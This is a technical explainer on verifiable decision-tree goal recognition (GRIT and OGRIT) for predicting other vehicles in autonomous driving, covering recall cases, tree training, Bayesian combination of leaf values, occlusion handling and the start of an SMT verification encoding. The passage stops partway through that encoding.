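# Verifiable and interpretable decision trees for predicting other road users in autonomous driving

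## Why a self-driving car must predict other drivers, and what a decision tree is

A self-driving car's cameras and lasers show where other vehicles are and how fast they are moving, but no sensor can measure what their drivers intend. The car must estimate early what those vehicles will do over the next few seconds, because braking and steering take time to have any effect. Most developers now use large neural networks for this. A smaller line of research uses decision trees, which reach an answer through a short sequence of simple tests, because a person can read a small tree and a computer program can prove statements about its outputs. The two main methods in that research are GRIT, which a group at the University of Edinburgh published in 2021, and its successor OGRIT.

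### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car, called the *ego vehicle*, is approaching a junction at 50 km/h in a country that drives on the right. Its route goes straight on. The driver of an oncoming car may also go straight on, in which case the two cars pass safely, or may turn left across the ego vehicle's path.

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design of a self-driving car as a chain of modules. The sensing layer collects data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A localisation module locates the ego vehicle on its map. Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects with positions and velocities. At the junction, the list contains one car, 60 metres away, travelling at 7 metres per second and slowing. Prediction forecasts where that car will go. Planning chooses a path and speed for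 the ego vehicle based on the forecast, and control converts the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

If a self-driving car predicts that an oncoming car will go straight on, it can reasonably hold its speed, and at 50 km/h it travels about 42 metres in three seconds. If the other driver turns left after all, the self-driving car has lost much of its room to brake. Predicting left turns that don't happen is also dangerous, because a car that brakes for each one risks being hit from behind.

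The forecast can be coarse, as in goal recognition, or fine, as in trajectory prediction. Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) define goal recognition in *GRIT* as inferring a probability for each place a vehicle may be heading, such as each exit of a junction, from the road layout and the movements of all the observed vehicles so far. For the oncoming car, the output might be two numbers, 0.7 for straight on and 0.3 for the left turn. Trajectory prediction estimates where the car will be at each moment. The DeMo++ trajectory model, which Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mind the Noise*, takes five seconds of a vehicle's history and outputs six possible paths over the next six seconds, each with a confidence score. At ten positions per second, the six paths contain 360 positions for one car.

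A driver's goal alone does not tell the planner everything it needs, because a driver whose goal is to turn left may go now or wait for the ego vehicle to pass. Brewitt and colleagues therefore present goal recognition as a first step that informs trajectory prediction. Some neural predictors include a similar step. *PlanTRansformer* (2026) describes one, TNT, that treats intention points as potential goals. *Efficient Virtuoso* (2025) describes methods that assign probabilities to future goal locations and then generate paths towards them.

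### How developers build predictors now

The oldest predictors extrapolated from a car's current motion. The standard tool, a Kalman filter, assumes something like constant speed or constant acceleration and produces a single future path, so it is poorly suited to a car that could go either of two ways at a junction. Salehi and colleagues trace the move from these methods through earlier neural networks to the Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input. The leading models on public benchmarks now use Transformers. In their systematic review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) call neural "black box" methods the predominant approach across self-driving more widely.

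Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a neural component called the World Decoder, which predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's own path. Waymo's very large "teacher" models are too big to run in a vehicle, so the company distils them by training smaller "student" models to imitate them. Tesla went further with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it replaced everything between camera input and control of the vehicle with one neural network, trained end to end.

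A decision tree that outputs goal probabilities fits a modular car, where the planner uses a forecast as input, but it has no obvious place in an end-to-end network. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends fewer, larger models on the ground that data should determine what is relevant, "rather than brittle human priors". This argument also counts against a small tree, because its short list of hand-picked measurements is such a prior.

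Waymo does warn in the same post that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes its decisions. Its answer is a separate onboard validation layer that, while the car is driving, checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Research on verifiable trees instead aims to check the predictor before the car drives. The two approaches are compatible, though a company that trusts its onboard layer may see less need to verify the predictor.

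### What a wrong prediction costs

Manufacturers in the United States must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they recall a vehicle over a safety defect, and in several of these reports they have identified prediction as the fault.

The earliest resembles the junction scene with the roles swapped. On 3 June 2022 a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming vehicle was doing about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. The software predicted that it would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and the Cruise car braked hard mid-turn. The other driver instead left the lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. CNN's *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after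 passenger injured in crash* (2022) reported "major" damage and minor passenger injuries.

Cruise recalled the software on 80 vehicles but disputed that the car had chosen badly. It said the car faced two risks and took the one less likely to end in a serious collision, and the police report put most of the fault on the speeding driver. Both points seem fair. The prediction was still wrong, and the error was one of goal recognition, since the driver's lane was good evidence for one exit but the driver took another. Cruise said that its updated software, with better prediction, would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

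Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, had a different kind of failure in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep coming, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped (Carrier Management, 2025). Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, attributes the failure to an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds over 40 mph. Creeping forward is weak evidence that a driver intends to pull out, and a planner has more reason to prepare for the car to stop if the predicted probability of pulling out is 0.6 than if it is 0.99.

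The other two cases involved vehicles whose motion the software did not represent well. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, and minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both low-speed collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. Nine months earlier, a Cruise car had run into the back of an articulated bus whose rear section hid its front section from view. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, but the bus was slowing down.

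Prediction errors are one of several causes of failure in self-driving cars. Even perfect prediction of other drivers would not have fixed the problems behind two recalls in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns software that might not detect heavy smoke.

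### Why average accuracy does not settle safety

Researchers usually score a predictor by its average performance on recorded traffic. That average can reveal little about rare but serious failures like the one in Cruise's filing. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, or about eight in a million. One event is weak evidence for any rate, but if this rate is roughly right, a test set of 10,000 left turns would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one such failure. Two predictors could therefore score the same on that test even if only one of them had the fault.

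The recordings also tend to be less noisy than the data a car collects while driving, because dataset builders have time to remove sensor and tracking noise afterwards. Salehi and colleagues put realistic noise back into the data for DeMo++ and found that its accuracy worsened by a factor of 1.3 at low noise and up to 3.9 at the highest. The highest noise level represents positions that other vehicles report by radio, so accuracy should worsen by less than a factor of 3.9 for a car relying on its own sensors.

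Gathering convincing statistics on a car's safety by driving it takes a very long time. Suppose failures occur at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about $e^{-rn}$, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So *n* miles without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without one, and a target ten times stricter takes three billion. Brewitt and colleagues, citing a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, also say that validating an autonomous vehicle takes on the order of billions of miles of data. They give formal proof as the alternative and cite work that includes a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli on "the infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software".

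Fleets have since driven a good part of that distance. If a kind of failure had never occurred in Waymo's 200 million miles, we could put its rate at no more than about one in 67 million miles. By its own comparison with human drivers, Waymo also claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. These figures are real evidence about the car as a whole, but much weaker evidence about a new predictor, because the miles were driven with a long series of software versions. The software changes quickly: Zoox had replaced its version on every affected car nine days after the Las Vegas crash. Simulation supplies far more miles at less cost, but it finds a failure only if the simulator produces the situation that causes it, and its designers could easily fail to think of a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

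A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody recorded, but it requires a precise statement of what to prove and a model simple enough to make the proof feasible. Decision trees are candidates because they are among the simplest learned models.

### How a decision tree works

A decision tree takes a list of *features*, which are measured quantities such as a car's speed or its angle in the lane. The root, at the top of the tree, tests one feature, typically by checking whether its value is below a number called the *threshold*. The result determines which of two branches to follow, and each branch leads to either another test or a *leaf*, which holds the output. The *depth* of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, and a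 tree of depth 7, the limit that Brewitt and colleagues set for GRIT, has at most 128.

Nobody has to write the tests by hand. An algorithm called CART, short for "classification and regression trees" and named after a 1984 book by Leo Breiman and colleagues, chooses them from recorded examples. Suppose a camera at the junction has recorded 100 oncoming cars, of which 40 turned left and 60 went straight on. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) CART looks for the test that best separates the two groups, and GRIT's version measures "best" by *information gain*, the amount by which a test reduces uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a group in which a share *p* of the cars turned, it is

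$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 when all the cars did the same thing and 1 bit when they split evenly. For the full group, *H*(0.4) = 0.971.

The test "speed below 8 metres per second" might split the cars into a slow group of 45, of which 35 turned, and a fast group of 55, of which 5 turned. The entropy of the slow group is *H*(35/45) = 0.764 and that of the fast group is *H*(5/55) = 0.439. Weighting each by its share of the cars gives 0.45 × 0.764 + 0.55 × 0.439 = 0.586. The information gain is the reduction in entropy, 0.971 − 0.586 = 0.385 bits.

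Another possible test is whether the car is angled more than 0.05 radians, about three degrees, towards the centre line. Of the 20 cars that are, 18 turned, as did 22 of the other 80. The same arithmetic gives a gain of 0.198 bits. Nearly all the cars that pass the angle test turned, but the test leaves most of the cars in a mixed group, so the speed test has the higher gain and becomes the root.

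CART then repeats the search inside each branch. Among the 45 slow cars the angle test is useful again, and adding it produces this tree:

```
Speed below 8 m/s?
├─ no  → 5 of 55 turned (0.09)
└─ yes → Angled more than 0.05 rad towards the centre line?
         ├─ no  → 18 of 27 turned (0.67)
         └─ yes → 17 of 18 turned (0.94)
```

The search is greedy, meaning that it picks the best single test at each point and never revises an earlier one. This keeps it fast, but it can miss features that are informative only in combination. For example, low speed is much less informative when a queue ahead is holding the car up, and a greedy search finds that pattern only if the test for speed or the test for a queue already looks good by itself.

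Unless it is stopped, CART keeps splitting until the leaves hold very few cars, and the last tests reflect chance patterns in the recording. Cost-complexity pruning cuts the tree back. It adds a penalty α for each leaf and keeps the tree with the lowest sum of remaining uncertainty and penalties. In the example, the angle test lowers the average entropy from 0.586 to 0.545 and adds one leaf, so pruning keeps it only if α is below about 0.04. A higher α therefore gives a smaller tree that fits the recording less closely.

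### Proof and readability are different things

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs that testing on samples would leave unchecked. If the proof fails, the attempt can produce a *counterexample*, an input for which the property is false.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model reaches its output. It depends on both the reader and the model, and researchers use the word in more than one sense.

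A model can be interpretable or verifiable without being both, though people often mention the two properties together, partly because small trees tend to have both. Suppose a neural network with millions of parameters has a final step that replaces any turning probability above 0.95 with 0.95. It is then easy to prove that the model never reports more than 95% confidence in a turn, but the proof doesn't show whether 95% was ever justified, and nobody can follow how the model arrives at a given number. Brewitt and colleagues compared their method with IGP2, an earlier goal-recognition method whose predictions are easy to explain because it works out the best route to each possible goal and measures how well the driver's movements so far fit that route. They consider verifying IGP2 infeasible because its planning takes so much computation.

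Someone can read a tree as small as the one above and still misjudge its properties. For example, the tree can give a car angled sharply towards the centre line less than an even chance of turning. A car doing 9 metres per second fails the first test, so the tree gives it a probability of 0.09 without testing its angle. A reader who has just seen the 0.94 leaf might miss this. A careful reader can catch it by eye in a tree with three leaves, but checking every path in a tree with 128 leaves calls for a program.

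## How a decision tree turns a vehicle's movements into goal probabilities

The three-leaf tree above predicts only whether an oncoming car will turn left. GRIT has to give a probability to every exit the car could take, so it runs a separate tree for each exit and combines the outputs with Bayes' rule. OGRIT uses the same design, but its trees work at more than one junction and when the view is partly blocked.

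### Goals, goal types and features

GRIT starts from a map and a set of possible goals that Brewitt and colleagues marked by hand at each site. These goals were the exits of the junction or roundabout, plus the ends of any lanes that run out of view. GRIT keeps only the goals that a given vehicle can legally reach from its current position. It finds them with Lanelet2, a software library for road maps, which searches the network of connected lanes using Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

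GRIT assigns no probability to a goal outside this set, however the vehicle moves. The driver in Cruise's 2022 crash went straight on from a right-turn lane. GRIT would have included that exit in the set only if the map allowed a lane change at that point.

Next, GRIT gives each remaining goal a goal type, such as going straight on or turning left. The same exit can be straight on for a car from the west and a left turn for a car from another road, and the evidence for the two differs, since slowing down, for instance, suggests a turn. GRIT therefore has one tree for each pair of goal and goal type, 47 in total across three junctions and a roundabout.

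Each tree takes as input a short list of features, computed separately for each goal. The table shows these features for one published case at Heckstrasse, a German junction where a car from the west can go straight on or turn left. A solver constructed this case while checking a property of the trees, so the car was not recorded in real traffic.

| Feature | Straight on | Turn left |
|---|---|---|
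| Length of path to goal | 78.09 m | 57.09 m |
| In the correct lane for the goal | yes | no |
| Speed | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration | −1 | −1 |
| Angle in lane | 0.03125 rad | 0.03125 rad |
| Distance to vehicle in front | 32.87 m | 32.87 m |
| Speed of vehicle in front | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to oncoming vehicle | none | none |

Most of the values describe the car and its surroundings, so they are the same in both columns. The path length and the correct lane depend on the goal. The distance to an oncoming vehicle can too, because the relevant traffic is in a lane that the car must cross to reach the goal.

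A tree compares numbers with thresholds, so even the absence of a vehicle needs a numerical value. The formulas that Brewitt and colleagues used for verification represent the absence of an oncoming vehicle as an oncoming distance of 100 metres, and a clear road ahead as a vehicle 100 metres away travelling at 20 metres per second. This works as long as the ego vehicle can see the whole road. If a building hides the oncoming lane, using these values would wrongly treat the lane as empty.

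### What a leaf holds

To train the trees, Brewitt and colleagues labelled each recorded vehicle with its true goal, which they defined as the first marked goal it came within a set distance of (1.5 metres at Heckstrasse). They discarded vehicles that reached no goal. They cut each remaining vehicle's recording off at its goal and took 11 evenly spaced moments from it, so the trees learn from early, weak evidence as well as from the moments just before the vehicle reaches its goal. Each training example pairs the features for one possible goal with a yes-or-no label for whether it was the vehicle's true goal.

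CART then grows and prunes each tree as described above, but GRIT does not store the plain fraction of "yes" examples in each leaf. In the earlier example, 17 of the 18 cars in one leaf turned left, a fraction of 0.94. That fraction depends partly on how well the features fit a left turn and partly on how common left turns were in the recording. Bayes' rule will account for how common each goal is separately, so using the plain fraction would count it twice.

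The remedy is to weight the examples so that the two answers carry equal total weight. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues (2023) write out the calculation in *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions*, the paper that introduced OGRIT. Let *N* be the number of training examples for a tree. In $N_G$ of them the vehicle was heading for the goal *G*, and in $N_{\bar G}$ it was not. Let $N_{nG}$ and $N_{n\bar G}$ be the same two counts among the examples that reach node *n*. Each example with goal *G* has the weight $N/N_G$, and each of the others has the weight $N/N_{\bar G}$, so the weighted counts at the node are

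$$a_n = \frac{N}{N_G}\,N_{nG}, \qquad b_n = \frac{N}{N_{\bar G}}\,N_{n\bar G}$$

The value of the node, $L_n$, is the first count as a share of both, $a_n/(a_n+b_n)$. Writing this out in full makes it easier to interpret, because *N* appears in every term and cancels:

$$L_n = \frac{N_{nG}/N_G}{N_{nG}/N_G + N_{n\bar G}/N_{\bar G}} = \frac{P(n\mid G)}{P(n\mid G)+P(n\mid \bar G)}$$

Here $P(n\mid G)$ is the share of examples with goal *G* that reach the node, and $P(n\mid \bar G)$ is the share of examples with other goals that reach it. For the invented junction, with 40 cars turning left and 60 going straight on, the leaves have the following values.

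| Leaf | Turned | Straight on | P(leaf given turn) | P(leaf given straight on) | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.833 | 0.13 |
| Slow, not angled | 18 | 9 | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.75 |
| Slow, angled | 17 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.017 | 0.96 |

In statistics, the likelihood of a left turn is the probability of the observed features given a left turn, which is the fourth column of the table. Both papers instead use "likelihood" for the leaf value. The fourth column adds up to 1 over the leaves, while the leaf values add up to 1.84. The two slow leaves have almost the same statistical likelihood, at 0.450 and 0.425, but their leaf values are 0.75 and 0.96 because cars going straight on seldom end up in the angled leaf.

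The leaf value is a rescaled *likelihood ratio*. If *r* is $P(n\mid G)$ divided by $P(n\mid \bar G)$, then $L = r/(1+r)$, which maps a ratio between zero and infinity to a value between 0 and 1. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015) derive the same expression in a paper written with particle physics in mind, *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*. They show that an ideal classifier trained to tell two kinds of sample apart outputs exactly this quantity, so $r = L/(1-L)$. For the angled leaf, the ratio is 25.5, meaning that a left-turning car is 25.5 times as likely to reach that leaf as a car going straight on.

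The plain fraction gives the same answer once it is corrected for class balance, using a formula from *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026). The odds in the leaf are 17 to 1, and the recording has 1.5 cars going straight on for each one that turned, so the corrected odds are 17 × 1.5 = 25.5 to 1.

Cranmer and colleagues expect trees to work less well in this role than smooth models when training data are scarce, because a tree's output changes in steps, with every vehicle in a leaf getting the same value. They use scores for hypothesis testing, where a score only has to rise and fall with the true ratio because a later calibration step can correct its scale. GRIT puts the tree's value directly into Bayes' rule, so errors of scale carry through to the goal probabilities.

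### Smoothing and edge weights

Small leaves can also produce values of 0. If 20 cars in a leaf went straight on and none turned, the formula gives a left turn a value of 0, and its probability under Bayes' rule is then 0 regardless of other information. *Laplace smoothing* prevents this by adding a small constant to the counts. With a constant of 1, which OGRIT uses, the left-turn value for that leaf becomes about 0.07. For GRIT, Brewitt and colleagues chose the constant separately for each site by testing a grid of values.

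OGRIT also requires at least 10 training examples in every leaf, but one vehicle can supply many of them, which weakens this safeguard. The training data include a sample of each vehicle every second from the viewpoint of every other vehicle that can see it, so a car that waits for two seconds in view of five others supplies about ten nearly identical examples.

Both methods express a leaf's value as 0.5, the value at the root, multiplied by the weight of each branch on the path to the leaf. The formula gives 0.5 at the root of every tree because all examples of both kinds reach it. A branch's weight is the child's value divided by the parent's. In the example, the node for slow cars has a value of 0.84, so the branch to it from the root has weight 0.84/0.5 = 1.68. The branch from that node to the angled leaf has weight 0.962/0.84 = 1.15. Multiplying 0.5 by both weights cancels the intermediate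 values and gives 0.96.

The weights show whether each test raised or lowered the value, but they can badly understate how much it changed the strength of the evidence. In GRIT's published tree for going straight on at Heckstrasse, being in the correct lane has weight 1.97, which raises the value from 0.5 to 0.985. The corresponding likelihood ratio rises from 1 to about 66, far more than the rough doubling the weight suggests. No weight on a branch from the root can exceed 2, however decisive the test, because a leaf value cannot exceed 1.

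### Bayes' rule with two goals

GRIT now has one leaf value for each goal the vehicle could reach. It multiplies each by the goal's *prior probability*, which is how often vehicles in the training data went for that goal, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$P(g\mid x) = \frac{L(x\mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{h} L(x\mid h)\,P(h)}$$

In the Heckstrasse case the leaf values are 0.04874 for going straight on and 0.9242 for turning left. The final probabilities are 0.2014 and 0.7985. Brewitt and colleagues' description of the case does not include the priors, but anyone can work them out from these four numbers. Dividing the formula for one goal by the formula for the other removes the sum:

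$$\frac{P(\text{straight}\mid x)}{P(\text{left}\mid x)} = \frac{L(x\mid \text{straight})}{L(x\mid \text{left})}\times\frac{P(\text{straight})}{P(\text{left})}$$

The left side is 0.2014/0.7985 = 0.2522, and the ratio of leaf values is 0.04874/0.9242 = 0.0527. The prior odds are therefore 0.2522/0.0527, or about 4.8 to 1 in favour of going straight on. Scaled to sum to 1, the priors are about 0.83 for straight on and 0.17 for left.

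The prior matters a lot here. With equal priors, the car would have a 5% chance of going straight on. That rises to 20% because most drivers at this junction go straight on, even though the car is barely moving and is angled slightly to the left.

With two goals, Bayes' rule still gives the correct answer when a rescaled ratio replaces the likelihood, provided the trees agree. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the strict likelihoods of the features under the two goals, the leaf values are $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$ and $p_2/(p_1+p_2)$, because a car that is not heading for goal 1 must be heading for goal 2. The two values have the same denominator, which cancels in Bayes' rule.

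If the trees were perfectly consistent, their leaf values would add up to 1. GRIT trains its trees separately, on features that differ by goal, and in the Heckstrasse case the values add up to 0.973. Even a gap this small can noticeably change the goal probabilities. The probability of going straight on would be 0.197 if the likelihood ratio came from the straight-on tree alone and 0.282 if it came from the left-turn tree alone. GRIT's formula gives 0.201.

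### Three or more goals

With three goals, the denominators no longer match, because each tree compares its own goal with a different mixture of the others. "Not turning left", for example, covers both going straight on and turning right, in proportion to how common they are. The resulting error can put the wrong goal first, even if every tree is perfect. In this invented example, the features fit a left turn very well, but left turns are rare.

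| Goal | Prior | Strict likelihood | Leaf value | Correct probability | GRIT's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.538 |
| Left | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.88 | 0.450 | 0.237 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.21 | 0.150 | 0.225 |

The left turn is the most probable goal, but GRIT's formula gives it about half the probability it should have. With only two goals, strong evidence for a left turn lowers the straight-on value by the right amount. Here, however, the straight-on tree compares going straight on with a mixture of turns, only a fifth of them to the left. This dilutes the evidence for a left turn, and the straight-on value stays at 0.40. The left-turn tree cannot compensate because its output cannot exceed 1.

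These numbers were chosen to exaggerate the effect. If the three goals are equally common and have strict likelihoods of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the formula gives the leading goal 0.55 instead of 0.62 and still ranks the goals correctly. But the error in the first example is in a bad direction for a self-driving car, because the car needs to anticipate rare turns across its path.

To correct this, one can convert each leaf value back to a likelihood ratio and multiply it by the prior odds of that goal against all the others. For the left turn, this gives odds of 7.36 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.818, or a probability of 0.45, which is the correct answer. Each leaf would still hold a fixed number, so the trees would be no harder to verify.

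With real trees, the corrected probabilities would not quite add up to 1, and dividing them by their total introduces another error. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting classifiers' probabilities, includes several that correct each class separately and then rescale this way, and warns that this may distort the classes' probabilities relative to one another. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that a set of probabilities can be right for each class on average and still be wrong as a whole. According to the review, this could matter in safety-critical uses, where an unlikely outcome may be the one with severe consequences. This concern applies to a planner deciding whether to brake for a possible left turn.

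### One tree for every junction

GRIT trains each tree for a particular exit. The tree for going straight on at Heckstrasse was trained on cars recorded there, so it could not be used at a junction without recordings. OGRIT removes this restriction by training one tree for each goal type and using it wherever a goal of that type occurs.

It also finds the goals automatically by following every connection on the map from the vehicle's current lane, up to a limited depth, until it reaches the nearest exits or visible lane ends. The ego vehicle has a detailed map, so it can list goals in places it cannot see.

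The goal types are straight-on, cross-road, exit-left, enter-left, exit-right, enter-right and exit-roundabout. "Enter" means joining a road with higher priority, and "exit" means leaving one. The distinction is useful because drivers often have to stop and give way before joining a main road, so a stationary car is weaker evidence against that kind of turn.

A tree that serves many junctions needs features that describe their layout. OGRIT's 15 base features include most of GRIT's and add others, such as the angle between the vehicle and its goal, the change of heading over the past second, and the number of roundabout exits between where the vehicle came in and where it might leave. At the roundabout in the recordings, drivers rarely left by the road they had come from, so the exit number was strong evidence of a driver's goal.

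OGRIT also uses different priors. GRIT bases its priors on how often vehicles chose each exit, but a new junction has no such counts. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues use uniform priors, which they describe as a simplification, so OGRIT's probabilities are the leaf values divided by their sum. For the Heckstrasse car, that would mean a 5% chance of going straight on instead of 20%. A company with traffic counts for a junction could base the priors on them without retraining any tree.

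A fixed list of goal types can leave out a driver's true goal, such as pulling into a driveway. Bayes' rule still makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1, so the output doesn't show that the true goal is missing. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues suggest that a later version could report the goal as "unknown" when every likelihood is low.

Strange behaviour would not make all the leaf values low, because of the formula used to calculate them. At a single junction, the goal that best fits the features fits them at least as well as any mixture of the other goals, so a perfect tree gives that goal a value of at least 0.5. Strict likelihoods could all be low at once, and OGRIT could compute them from the counts it already uses.

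### Working out what the ego vehicle cannot see

OGRIT represents the scene from above in two dimensions, with buildings and vehicles as polygons. For each obstacle, it draws two straight lines from the centre of the ego vehicle to the corners of the obstacle that give the widest angle between the lines. It extends both lines to 100 metres and treats the area between them, beyond the obstacle, as occluded. A van two metres across and ten metres away hides a wedge about 20 metres wide at the far end. OGRIT also treats everything more than 100 metres away as occluded, since sensors have a limited range.

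The resulting map shows where a vehicle could be hidden, but OGRIT does not estimate whether one is there. A vehicle counts as hidden only if its whole outline lies inside an occluded region. The two-dimensional representation ignores height, so a low wall blocks the view as completely as a house does.

This calculation also makes it possible to train on recordings from drones hovering overhead, in which no vehicle is occluded. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and worked out what would have been hidden from it.

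Eight of the 15 base features can be missing because of occlusion: the vehicle's speed, acceleration, recent change of heading and roundabout exit number, and the distance and speed of both the vehicle in front and the oncoming vehicle. For these, OGRIT adds yes-or-no *indicator features* that record whether the value is missing. The indicator for the oncoming vehicle is true if a vehicle could be in a hidden part of the oncoming lane, and false if the ego vehicle can see that the lane is empty. GRIT's coding did not distinguish these cases.

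One alternative for handling missing values is to average the tree's output over the values the missing feature might have, but Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues say this makes the trees harder to interpret and perhaps impossible to verify. Another is to train a new tree for each prediction using only the features available at that moment, which is too slow for a moving car. OGRIT instead restricts where a test may appear. A tree may test the distance to an oncoming vehicle only below a node that has checked the indicator and found the value present, so it never tests a missing value.

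### Why training has to look one step ahead

This restriction conflicts with the greedy search that CART uses. Suppose the training data for one node contain 100 stationary cars, 50 of which then turned left across the oncoming lane (these numbers are again invented). The oncoming lane was hidden in 40 of these cases and visible in the other 60, and half of the cars in each group turned.

Splitting on the indicator alone gives an information gain of 0, because both branches are split as evenly as the full group. But among the 60 visible cases, the distance to the oncoming vehicle is very informative. In 30 of them a vehicle was close, and 27 of the waiting cars turned once it had passed. In the other 30 the lane was clear, so the cars had stopped for some other reason, and only 3 turned. Splitting the 60 cases by distance lowers their entropy by 0.531 bits, from 1 to 0.469. Since the test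 applies to 60% of the cars, the gain for the whole node is 0.6 × 0.531 ≈ 0.32 bits.

A greedy search never finds that gain. It can't test the distance until it has tested the indicator, and testing the indicator alone gives a gain of 0. The search therefore chooses any other feature with a gain above 0, at this node and at every node below it where the same pattern holds. In real data, occlusion will often be slightly informative, perhaps because it happens more on some approaches than others. Greedy search might then add the indicator eventually, but only after weaker tests had used up many of the tree's seven levels.

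OGRIT's training algorithm fixes this by scoring an indicator together with the test that it would permit. For each feature that may be missing, and whose indicator the path has not yet tested, the score is

$$\text{gain of indicator} + \text{gain of the best test on the feature, where it is known} - \lambda$$

In the example, the score is 0 + 0.32 − λ. The algorithm compares this score with the ordinary gain of every test already allowed and picks the highest. If the indicator has the highest score, the algorithm adds only the indicator to the tree at this point, then continues the search in both branches. In the branch where the distance is known, it becomes an ordinary candidate, and in the example the algorithm would probably choose it at the next step. In the branch where the distance is missing, the tree has to use other features.

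The penalty λ accounts for the pair adding two tests to the tree when the alternatives add only one. OGRIT uses the same penalty when pruning, where the earlier example called it α. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 0.0001, which gave the true goal the highest probability on separate validation data. At that size, the penalty affects the choice between a pair and a single test only when their scores are nearly equal.

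Looking one step ahead solves the problem that the indicators create, but the search is otherwise still greedy. If two hidden features are informative only in combination, the algorithm scores each separately and may choose neither. It may also miss the earlier combination of low speed and a queue ahead, because neither of those tests is an indicator.

OGRIT computes occlusion only from the ego vehicle's position. If the ego vehicle can see that the road is clear, a driver who slows down because a parked lorry blocks their view may look like a driver who is about to turn. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues list this as a case OGRIT does not handle. The trees have no feature for what the other driver can see, so they cannot distinguish the two drivers, and a proof about their outputs would not distinguish them either.

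## How a solver proves a property of a tree

Brewitt and colleagues' method for proving properties of GRIT is easiest to follow on a predictor small enough to check by hand. In this invented example, a car approaches a junction with one lane for going straight and another for turning left. The predictor has one tree for each goal, and the goals have equal priors.

```
Straight-on tree
In the straight-on lane?
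├─ no  → 0.10
└─ yes → Angled more than 0.05 rad to the left?
         ├─ yes → 0.29
         └─ no  → 0.80

Left-turn tree
In the left-turn lane?
├─ yes → 0.85
└─ no  → Speed below 8 m/s?
         ├─ yes → 0.60
         └─ no  → 0.15
```

The 0.29 leaf resembles one in GRIT's published tree for going straight on at Heckstrasse. In that tree, a car in the correct lane but angled more than 0.05 radians to the left gets a likelihood of 0.291.

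Suppose an engineer wants to prove two properties for any car in the straight-on lane. The *ranking property* is that going straight on is the car's most probable goal. The less demanding *floor property* is that the probability of going straight on is above 0.3.

### Writing the trees as formulas

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a set of formulas, which may include arithmetic, and checks whether they can all be true together. The engineer therefore has to write the trees as formulas.

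Brewitt and colleagues create one Boolean (true or false) variable for each node of a tree. The variable is true if the car's features lead to that node. The root's variable is always true. A child's variable is true when its parent's variable is true and the result of the parent's test leads to that child.

For the straight-on tree, let *c* mean that the car is in the straight-on lane, and let *a* be its angle to the left in radians. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The five nodes are then

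$$s_0 = \text{true}, \qquad s_1 = s_0 \wedge \neg c, \qquad s_2 = s_0 \wedge c$$

$$s_3 = s_2 \wedge (a > 0.05), \qquad s_4 = s_2 \wedge \neg(a > 0.05)$$

Three of these nodes are leaves, and each leaf fixes the likelihood $L_S$ that the tree outputs:

$$s_1 \Rightarrow L_S = 0.10, \qquad s_3 \Rightarrow L_S = 0.29, \qquad s_4 \Rightarrow L_S = 0.80$$

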